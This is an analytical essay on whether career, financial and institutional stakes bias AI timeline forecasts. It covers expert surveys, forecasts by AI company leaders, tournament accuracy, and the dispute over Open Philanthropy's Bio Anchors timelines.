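Researchers may also prefer a date that helps their careers. If AI is 15 to 25 years away, they can say that their work matters, and nobody can prove them wrong before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of expert forecasts and 39% of non-expert forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that this range was popular and that experts knew no more than anyone else.

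Armstrong and Sotala made a mistake when they compared experts with non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet column they had used recorded how each person reached a forecast, not whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by the forecaster's field.

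| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People working on AGI have the most to gain from a date in the convenient range, and they chose one twice as often as other AI researchers did. A career motive would produce this pattern, but so would selection, because someone who thinks AGI is 75 years away is unlikely to spend a career on it. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and one or two people could considerably change the figures for the smaller groups.

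### Do optimists become AGI researchers?

AI Impacts thought selection was the more likely explanation and tried to estimate how large the effect was. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates in forecasts made since 2000 as 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else.

According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI. These people also make most public forecasts. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. Collected forecasts would therefore be too early on average.

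Nobody could measure the size of this effect directly, so AI Impacts used the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit. The limit was two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and outsiders. Outsiders might be too pessimistic, but AI Impacts assigned most of the error to insiders because there are far more outsiders.

That last step assumes that people as a whole are about right. The gap could instead exist because AGI researchers know more about AGI, which AI Impacts concedes it can't rule out. The sample was also small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the remaining groups. A separate survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found little difference between the forecasts of computer scientists and those of other academics.

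Later surveys make it look less likely that the insiders' forecasts were too early. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the launch of ChatGPT.

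In a single year, mainstream researchers moved their forecast 13 years closer to the AGI researchers' date. If the AGI researchers had been too hopeful, new evidence should have led them to choose later dates, but instead it led mainstream researchers to choose earlier ones. AI Impacts may well have been right that optimists join the field, but it inferred that their dates were too early from other people's disagreement, when nobody could yet know which side was wrong.

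### What different experts expect now

The best current data come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Open Philanthropy, which has published its own timelines, helped pay for it. The panel's 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

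If stakes strongly influenced forecasts, the industry group should expect faster progress than the economists, but Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups of experts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

This is good evidence that working in the industry does not have a large effect on forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about the companies with the most at stake. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected much faster progress, the group's median might not show it, because the other 56 outnumber them.

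The gap between experts and the public is larger. In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but when they differed, they usually expected less progress.

That last difference had partly reversed by the spring of 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, in which panelists answered questions about a test from METR, an independent AI evaluator. METR measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the longest that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasts below are for software tasks and an 80% success rate.

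| Group | Median year for eight-hour tasks | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Share who expect AI to be good for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours | 69.8% |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours | 42.0% |

Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had. They also gave dates at least as early as the experts did, though they have no particular career in AI to protect. This makes it hard to explain the experts' dates by what they stand to gain.

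The panel also forecast AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. For experts, that implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so their overall median is somewhere in the late 2050s. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

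AI Impacts had suggested checking for wishful thinking by seeing whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. The three groups in the table fit that pattern, since the public is the least hopeful and expects AI the latest. But the table has only three groups, and people who know more about AI may be more hopeful and expect it sooner for separate reasons.

### Who underestimated progress?

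The Forecasting Research Institute also has forecasts old enough to check. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

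| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had less reason to want fast progress, but they underestimated it by more.

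The same tournament asked about climate technology, and both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts.

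In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the generalists. The difference might come from the specialists' stake in the field, from optimists being more likely to enter it, or from what the specialists knew. Expecting more progress made them more accurate about AI, which moved fast, and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which moved slowly. Looking at only one field would therefore be misleading, since insiders seem to know best in AI and to be too hopeful in climate technology.

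The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a formula that just extended existing trends.

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. When the panel's eighth wave opened in April 2026, the record on METR's test was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and about 20 minutes below the experts' median forecast.

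Mathematics moved faster still. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem for which nobody could predict when a solution would come.

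### Company leaders

The leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates than the panel does. They also have the most obvious stake, because a company that seems close to AGI can more easily attract investors and talented researchers.

| Leader | Date of statement | Forecast | When it comes due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and maybe all humans by 2027 or 2028 | First date has passed |
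| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably developed during President Trump's second term | January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI maybe in five to ten years, possibly nearer five | 2030 to 2035 |

Only Musk's first predicted date has passed, and it was too early on any ordinary reading. In April 2026, the best AI on METR's test could achieve an 80% success rate only on tasks that take an expert up to an hour and a half, and a competent programmer could easily complete longer ones. It is unclear how early the date was, because Musk never defined what surpassing a human would involve.

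The deadline for Amodei's forecast is a year away. In March 2025 Anthropic also told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. The Riemann proof makes that look much more plausible for mathematics than it did then, though a mathematician guided the work and most disciplines are not like mathematics.

All four leaders have money and standing at stake, yet their dates range from the end of 2025 to 2035. Hassabis might give later dates than Musk because Google can pay for his research, which leaves him with less need to impress investors. Or he might have a different view of the science.

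Selection is probably stronger in AI than in any other field. Few people found a company to build AGI if they think it is a century away, and investors are unlikely to back those who do. Leaders also see their companies' models before the public does, so knowledge that the panel lacks could explain some of the gap between their forecasts and the panel's.

Murphy and colleagues compared the leaders' claims with a panel of experts' answers to a question about three scenarios for 2030. The experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each scenario. The average expert expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario, which is the closest to the leaders' claims, and 28% to choose the "slow" one. Murphy and colleagues first published these figures as probabilities, then corrected the wording. An expert could be almost certain that the rapid scenario won't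 happen and still expect a fifth of the panel to choose it. The leaders expect faster progress than the panel, but the answers to this question don't measure how much faster.

### Statements that seem to go against interest

Company leaders don't always give optimistic accounts of AI. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Many early timelines depend on such a speed-up. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the panel's fourth wave was about AI research because some experts expect this speed-up to cause an explosion in what AI can do.

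The report was unlikely to help the lab excite investors, but it might well have helped it calm regulators. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements might be honest, since the lab could have changed in the meantime or measured progress differently. But someone who heard only the first would have a very different idea of how close the lab was than someone who heard only the second.

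People who call for a slowdown seem to have more to lose by it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Few people would ask for that if they thought such models were decades away.

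David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", accusing the companies of seeking rules that would serve them, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that smaller rivals can't, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the employees' letter, because most of the signers have little control over strategy and many presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. The letter is fairly good evidence that many insiders sincerely expect rapid progress, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

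### Safety researchers and sceptics

People who work on AI risk have a stake in early dates too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the forecasts of 421 people recruited by the website AI Digest, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. This group is a clear exception to the idea that people expect AI soon because they want it.

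The forecasters underestimated dangerous abilities in the two clearest cases, when they should have overestimated them if alarm had distorted their forecasts. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 62%, and the result was 82%. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", and it did. They also expected three leading companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

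They did overestimate how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, saying 2% when the answer was about 0.6%. A campaigner might hope for the higher figure, but the error could equally come from spending too much time with people who worry about AI.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the tests than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI Futures Project, whose members are known for short timelines, helped write the assessment, so it wasn't fully independent.

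The same group also judged, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the speed predicted in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. At that rate, a development the scenario placed two years ahead would take 2.2 to 2.9 years. This is a bias towards early dates, but it is small compared with the decades that separate most forecasters.

Sceptics also have reputations to protect. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks has been publicly marking dated predictions he made on January 1, 2018. Few forecasters on either side have been so open. Many of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year, and he marks them correct if the event hasn't happened when that year begins. This format can show that he was too pessimistic but not that he was too optimistic, since an event that arrives fifty years later still counts as a success.

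Superforecasters now have a stake too, because AI can do their job. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to a summary of when superforecasters expect AI to beat them on a forecasting test. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and argues for combining them with AI. A few months later, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters' median. People and AI together might still beat either alone, so this finding doesn't refute Good Judgment. But Good Judgment's doubts deserve the same skepticism as an AI laboratory's enthusiasm.

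### How much of a gap comes from the stake?

A gap between two groups' forecasts should be larger than the gaps that appear when stakes are the same before anyone attributes it to a stake. Grace and colleagues measured some of these gaps. They asked a random half of their respondents for the year by which AI would have a given probability of reaching a milestone, and the other half for the probability that it would do so by a given year. The 50% date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. This 17-year difference, due to wording alone, is almost as large as the 18-year gap that once separated AGI researchers from other AI researchers.

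Forecasts vary even more with how the question defines the event. The date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of full automation moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about every occupation instead of every task, though the two events sound nearly identical. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia also expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America, and no obvious stake explains the difference.

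Working in the AI industry seems to explain very little of the disagreement between experts' forecasts. In LEAP's first three surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Since the four professional groups gave similar answers, most of the disagreement must be between people in the same line of work. These people may have different personal stakes, such as shares or a public reputation for holding a particular view, but nobody has measured those.

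Amodei, a company leader, gives a date of 2027, which is about 30 years earlier than the LEAP experts' overall median for AGI. The two forecasts use different definitions, and LEAP also requires most of its panel to agree that AGI exists, which could easily add years. The rest of the gap could come from what company leaders know, from the kind of person who founds an AI company, or from what leaders gain by being believed. That gain might account for none of it or for more than a decade, and comparing the groups' dates can't narrow that range.

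## Did Open Philanthropy's position as a funder distort its AI timelines?

Open Philanthropy is easier to examine than the AI companies because its staff have published probabilities and their reasoning since 2016. In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the organisation had convinced itself that AI timelines were long and then directed the field's funding accordingly.

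Open Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on which grants to make, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most of its work is not about AI, but it became one of the largest funders of research on AI's dangers.

### What its staff forecast

In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, based largely on judgement and conversations with technical advisers. Open Philanthropy later described this view as "very contentious" in a note. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, made a far more detailed forecast in *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*, usually known as Bio Anchors.

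Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. Researchers count the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. She estimated how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020 and how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount. She then estimated how fast cheaper chips and larger budgets would raise the amount a company or government could buy. Transformative AI becomes affordable once one of them can buy enough computation to train it.

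Nobody knew how much computation training would take, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, gave each a probability and combined them.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs while growing up | 10^28 |
| Short-horizon network | A network of roughly brain size that gets feedback quickly | 10^31 |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
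| Medium-horizon network | A similar brain-sized network with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with very slow feedback | 10^38 |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |

Suppose training needs 10^31 FLOP, and better algorithms halve that requirement every three years. Suppose also that the richest lab can afford 10^26 FLOP, and that more money and better chips double that amount every year. The lab is short by a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 doublings. The gap closes by one and a third doublings a year, so the lab catches up in about twelve and a half years. If training needs a thousand times as much, catching up takes seven and a half years longer. Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve, which pushes the dates for the most demanding anchors later still.

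Her median forecast was near 2050. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Karnofsky said that figures he published in 2021 were the best public account of his views that year and for several years before. They put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. Both have since moved their forecasts much earlier.

| Forecaster and year | Chance by 2036 | Median date |
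|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | At least 10% | Not given |
| Cotra, 2020 | About 15% | About 2050 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | At least 10% | About 2060 |
| Cotra, 2022 | About 35% | About 2040 |
| Karnofsky, 2025 | Over 50% | About 2031 |

The "at least" matters because in 2021 Karnofsky could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40 or 50%, but not with anyone who put it below 10%.

These dates are also for a more demanding event than AGI. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, at 20 to 30% a year instead of 2 or 3%. Her definition assumes people use the software wherever it would be profitable, so slow adoption alone would not disqualify it. But AI could match professionals at nearly all mental work and still not speed up growth that much, for example because factories and laboratories take time to build.

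### What Yudkowsky alleges

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has sought money from Open Philanthropy. He posted his accusation on two forums and invited people who knew the organisation to refute it.

He alleges that a median timeline of 30 years or more and a low estimate of the danger determined who received funding. He recalls Open Philanthropy's staff telling him that two reports represented its view: Cotra's, and Joe Carlsmith's, which put the risk of disaster from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He understood that MIRI should write its applications with those premises in mind. He also alleges that the organisation promoted these beliefs publicly at the expense of better ones. To change his mind, someone would have to show that, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people with shorter timelines had directed substantial sums or the organisation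 had put its reputation behind them. He would not count evidence that staff were free to disagree in meetings.

Yudkowsky attributes the late dates to both error and incentives. In a 2021 essay, he had argued that forecasters can't use biology to predict when AI will arrive, because engineers reach their results by different routes from nature's. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he called the estimates "ultimately self-serving". He thought the organisation had never grasped how hard it is to keep one's beliefs free of "what plays well with our funders and friends". He accepts that the staff were earnest, so he is accusing them of motivated reasoning, not strategic forecasting.

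The two reasons concern different parts of the signed error. If brains are a bad guide to AI, a researcher with nothing to gain would have made the same mistake by using them, so the mistake is part of T − F₀. Only the complaint about funders and friends concerns F₀ − F, and Yudkowsky offers much less support for it. He doesn't explain why a date near 2050 would have pleased donors more than one near 2035.

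### Did late dates control the money?

In one reply, a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median AI timeline of 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised Open Philanthropy's views around 2020. Open Philanthropy, however, said in introducing a 2024 list of its staff's writings on AI that it has no institutional view, and that its staff and grantees often disagree.

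Those who replied disputed the conclusions drawn from the median. Another commenter remembered that many of the staff had medians under 30 years, and that many thought their grants could make more difference if AI came soon. His impression was that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios where AI arrived early and the risk was high. Karnofsky wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what the organisation should be doing if it had ten, five or three years left.

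This testimony comes from people who were involved or sympathetic, and nobody in the thread sorted the actual grants by the timeline they assumed. But Karnofsky's 2016 post supports it. In that post, AI's priority depended on a 10% chance of early arrival, and a funder guided only by its median forecast would hardly have reasoned that way.

The replies also describe Open Philanthropy work that pointed to earlier dates. Tom Davidson, another researcher there, built a model of how AI that can do part of the work of research would speed up the rest. The model builds on the core of Bio Anchors, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, but it implied significantly shorter timelines than Cotra's report. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT's release, but a commenter who had helped to program the model said that the basic argument was in place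 by December 2021 and that a nearly final report was ready well before ChatGPT. That account is evidence against the cynical reading that the funder changed its position only once early dates had become respectable. Davidson also thanks Yudkowsky for feedback in the acknowledgements of his *Takeoff speeds report*.

That is good evidence that the organisation didn't suppress work pointing to early dates. It is weaker evidence on Yudkowsky's main point, since a funder can have a model for a year without changing any grants because of it. In 2021 Open Philanthropy had also published a report by Davidson that based its forecast on how long past technologies took to develop, and its dates were significantly later than Cotra's.

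### Was it promoting the date or publishing it?

Yudkowsky compares the funder to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship. While others shout for people to get to the lifeboats, this passenger announces that expert analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship sinking within a week. People who were starting to worry sit down again, even though the number may sound like a warning.

One commenter answered that the man in the suit was also among the few people preparing for the ship to sink sooner. Yudkowsky replied that whether this excuses him depends on what would have happened without him. Open Philanthropy may have made concern about the danger respectable, or it may have drawn attention away from people who thought the danger was more urgent. The two sides agree on most of the facts here but disagree about what would have happened without Open Philanthropy, which nobody can observe.

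Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who disagreed with parts of the reports when they came out, saw them as honest attempts to open their reasoning to criticism. He found it slightly confusing that the writers worked for a big funder, but thought it mattered much more that anyone was doing such work. Yudkowsky says he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled Cotra's estimate as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on.

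The organisation's research shaped what its leader told the public. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* summarised the case for a general audience and asked why experts had reached no robust consensus. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* found that six of the nine pieces in his summary table concerned Open Philanthropy's analyses. Its reviewers suggested using more outside sources, but they judged that his probabilities could fairly be inferred from the nine pieces, which seemed to be the best evidence available. If the organisation's researchers shared a bias, it would have appeared in all six pieces about their analyses.

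### Decisions that hold up under several timelines

Karnofsky also denies that a bad forecast implies a bad decision. He compares himself to a trader, who can make good decisions about whether to buy a share and how to hedge without working out the full probability distribution of its future price. A 10 to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 seemed to him more than enough to justify urgent action, so a more exact number would have changed little.

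Whether that is right depends on the options the funder is choosing between. Suppose a funder can pay for either a short research project or a doctoral programme. The project does 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives within 15 years and 2 units if it arrives later. The programme does no good if AI arrives early and 6 units if it arrives late. If the funder thinks early arrival has a 10% chance, the project is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 units on average and the programme is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The project is better only if the probability of early arrival is above 2/7, or about 29%.

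A funder who says 10% when the evidence supports 20% therefore still picks the right grant, but one who says 15% when the evidence supports 35% picks the wrong one. Cotra's estimate for 2036 rose from 15% to 35% between 2020 and 2022. A third grant, worth 5 units whenever AI arrives, would be at most one unit worse than the best choice at any probability from zero to 50%. If a funder can find grants like that, the argument over dates matters much less.

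Karnofsky thinks that following the advice of the people who forecast the earliest dates would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for technical safety research and less effort on policy, and some measured success by how much money was given out. Yudkowsky replies that a funder's expectations affect the research itself as well as the size of the grant. In his view, researchers who hear that AI is probably decades away and probably won't kill everyone, but that somebody will pay for papers just in case, tend to write papers that do net harm. A commenter who remembered Open Philanthropy's staff thought this was a poor description of their attitudes.

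### Do grantees copy the funder's dates?

Yudkowsky expects the people a funder supports to agree with it, both because the funder selects people who think as it does and because those people know "where their bread is buttered". He has no estimate of how much each reason contributes.

Open Philanthropy took some precautions, such as declining to tell the researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI what its staff believed. This frustrated the researcher, who argued that the group was too opinionated to be swayed. Karnofsky has written that the organisation tried to be cautious about its power and hesitated to be pushy about most matters. But Yudkowsky remembers staff telling him which reports to address, which seems hard to reconcile with these precautions. Both accounts could be true if they describe different staff or different years.

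Yudkowsky cited superforecasters as an example of forecasters pleasing a funder, saying they had given AI only a 1% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The figure in the 2022 persuasion tournament was 2.3%. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' later research. The superforecasters also expected slower AI progress than the funder they were supposedly pleasing. Bio Anchors had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while the superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2050 to cost $300 million. Kokotajlo found those numbers so baffling that he pretends the group gave more reasonable ones.

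Yudkowsky suggested that the forecasters might have sensed that the funder wanted them to disagree with it only by predicting later dates. He cited the prizes in its AI Worldviews Contest as a sign of the same preference. His opponent replied that one could just as easily argue the reverse, since a cautious institution might want forecasters more extreme than itself so that its own view looked moderate. If the funder's wishes could explain forecasts on either side of its own, the forecasts are very weak evidence of whether it influenced them. Yudkowsky accepted that the forecasters may have been honest and just bad at predicting AI.

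In one case, Open Philanthropy did pay for forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its technical advisers, commissioned predictions of AI progress from the forecasting company Hypermind, which Open Philanthropy paid directly. Those forecasters underestimated progress badly, as did some skilled AI specialists whom Steinhardt consulted as a check.

Safety researchers don't seem to have converged on the funder's dates either. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a reader urged Open Philanthropy to find out why it disagreed with safety researchers and to spend part of its budget as though they were right. In 2017, Toby Ord ran a private exercise with eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each of whom drew a curve for when AGI would arrive without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054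 and 2079, with a group median of 2034.

Ord offers these dates to show that "Oxford EAs", whom Yudkowsky had included in his accusation, did not all share a 30-year median. The dates also show how much a public record can miss. Karnofsky defended himself by saying he knew of very few people who had published comparably specific forecasts that now look better, but eight people had written down such forecasts without publishing them.

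### How the forecasts have fared

Transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026. AI systems could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and one had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the world economy was growing far more slowly than 20% a year. A commenter called titotal pointed out to Yudkowsky that nobody can yet say the timelines were bad, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, still puts his median for Cotra's strict definition around 2045.

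The forecasters have changed their forecasts substantially, though, because of progress in AI. Karnofsky allows that his old timelines may have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, Cotra's 2020 median will have been 15 years too late (a signed error of −15 years).

Her probabilities would look better than her median. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and an imaginary rival might have given it 40%. If it arrives by then, the rival will have assigned 2.7 times as much probability to what happened as she did. If it doesn't, she will have assigned 1.4 times as much as the rival. The rival could win by more, but neither result would show that the loser had been foolish.

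Some of the error has ordinary explanations. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI thinks Bio Anchors' forecast was too late mainly because it left out the help that AI would give to AI research, which Davidson's model added. Cotra also made cautious assumptions about algorithmic progress. Her main source found that the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition task had halved about every 16 months, but she assumed halving times of two to three and a half years for the six anchors. In the worked example above, a 16-month halving time would bring the date forward by three years. One of her advisers had read older data as supporting halving times of 13 to 36 months, so most of her assumed times were long but defensible.

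Yudkowsky's record is harder to score. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would have killed everyone by 2030, though he said at the time that the bet wasn't very serious. In a December 2022 post quoted under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here", and that children conceived then might live to see kindergarten. From these, one commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that can kill everyone and run the economy by itself, and guessed that Cotra's equivalent in 2020 would have been about 2056. On that reading, Yudkowsky does better than Cotra if such AI exists before 2037, which the commenter thought was about 55% likely. Yudkowsky objects that he had told Cotra only that nobody knew the date and that hers was too late.

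He also has a stake, because his reputation rests on decades of warnings about AI and MIRI competed for Open Philanthropy's money. A reader who discounts the funder's late dates for AI because of its interests should discount his early dates too.

### Which date suited the funder?

Open Philanthropy had several interests in a date for AI:

| Stake | Date it favours |
|---|---|
| Slow, long-term grants | Late |
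| Keeping AI a top priority | A real chance of arrival within 20 years |
| Standing with academics | Late, or close to the usual expert view |
| Personal ties to AI companies | Early |
| Not encouraging a race to build AI | Late in public, whatever people believe in private |

The evidence that Open Philanthropy had a stake in its standing with academics is partly hearsay. A commenter had heard that when its staff interviewed academics about funding AI research, the academics dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that the staff feared for their own credibility. The commenter added that, according to Open Philanthropy's report on a grant to MIRI, it could have justified anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. A funder with that concern may well also worry about how its AI timelines look.

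The ties to AI companies are better documented, because Karnofsky disclosed them himself. His wife is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, where he once sat on the board. She owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI. Her pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares is not legally binding and doesn't cover her OpenAI shares. Karnofsky has said he isn't claiming that his views are unaffected by the conflict. The technical advisers he talked to most in 2016 were close friends, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. He warned at the time that they were not a representative sample and that relying on them was risky.

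The reason for public silence comes from one person's memory of a private talk in 2018. In that talk, two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy said they took early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that others would conclude AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was dangerous. If Open Philanthropy's staff thought the same way, they had a reason to publish later dates than they believed.

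Nobody could have predicted from the table alone which way the forecasts would lean. Three of the stakes favour a late date and one favours an early date, and forecasting a modest chance of arrival within 20 years would serve several of them at once. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast was almost exactly that. But he gave his probability as a minimum, and it was well above what most people then assumed, so it can't have much improved his standing with sceptical academics.

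The 2021 forecast is more informative, because by then his wife was helping to run Anthropic. His family's shares stood to gain if people expected powerful AI soon, yet he published a median of 2060. That went against the family's financial interest, though it fits the academic stake. His later move to about 2031 fits the financial interest much better. But surveyed AI researchers, most of whom have no such family ties, also moved their forecasts sharply earlier after ChatGPT, so his change can be explained without a financial motive.

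Those researchers are the closest thing to a comparison group, because they had no grants to defend. Their 50% date for machines that can do every task was about 2060 in both 2016 and 2022, about the same as Karnofsky's, though the definitions differ. A forecaster protecting a reputation would also have stayed near that consensus, so the match doesn't prove that Karnofsky was unbiased. But it does mean that Open Philanthropy's late dates can be explained without its position as a funder.

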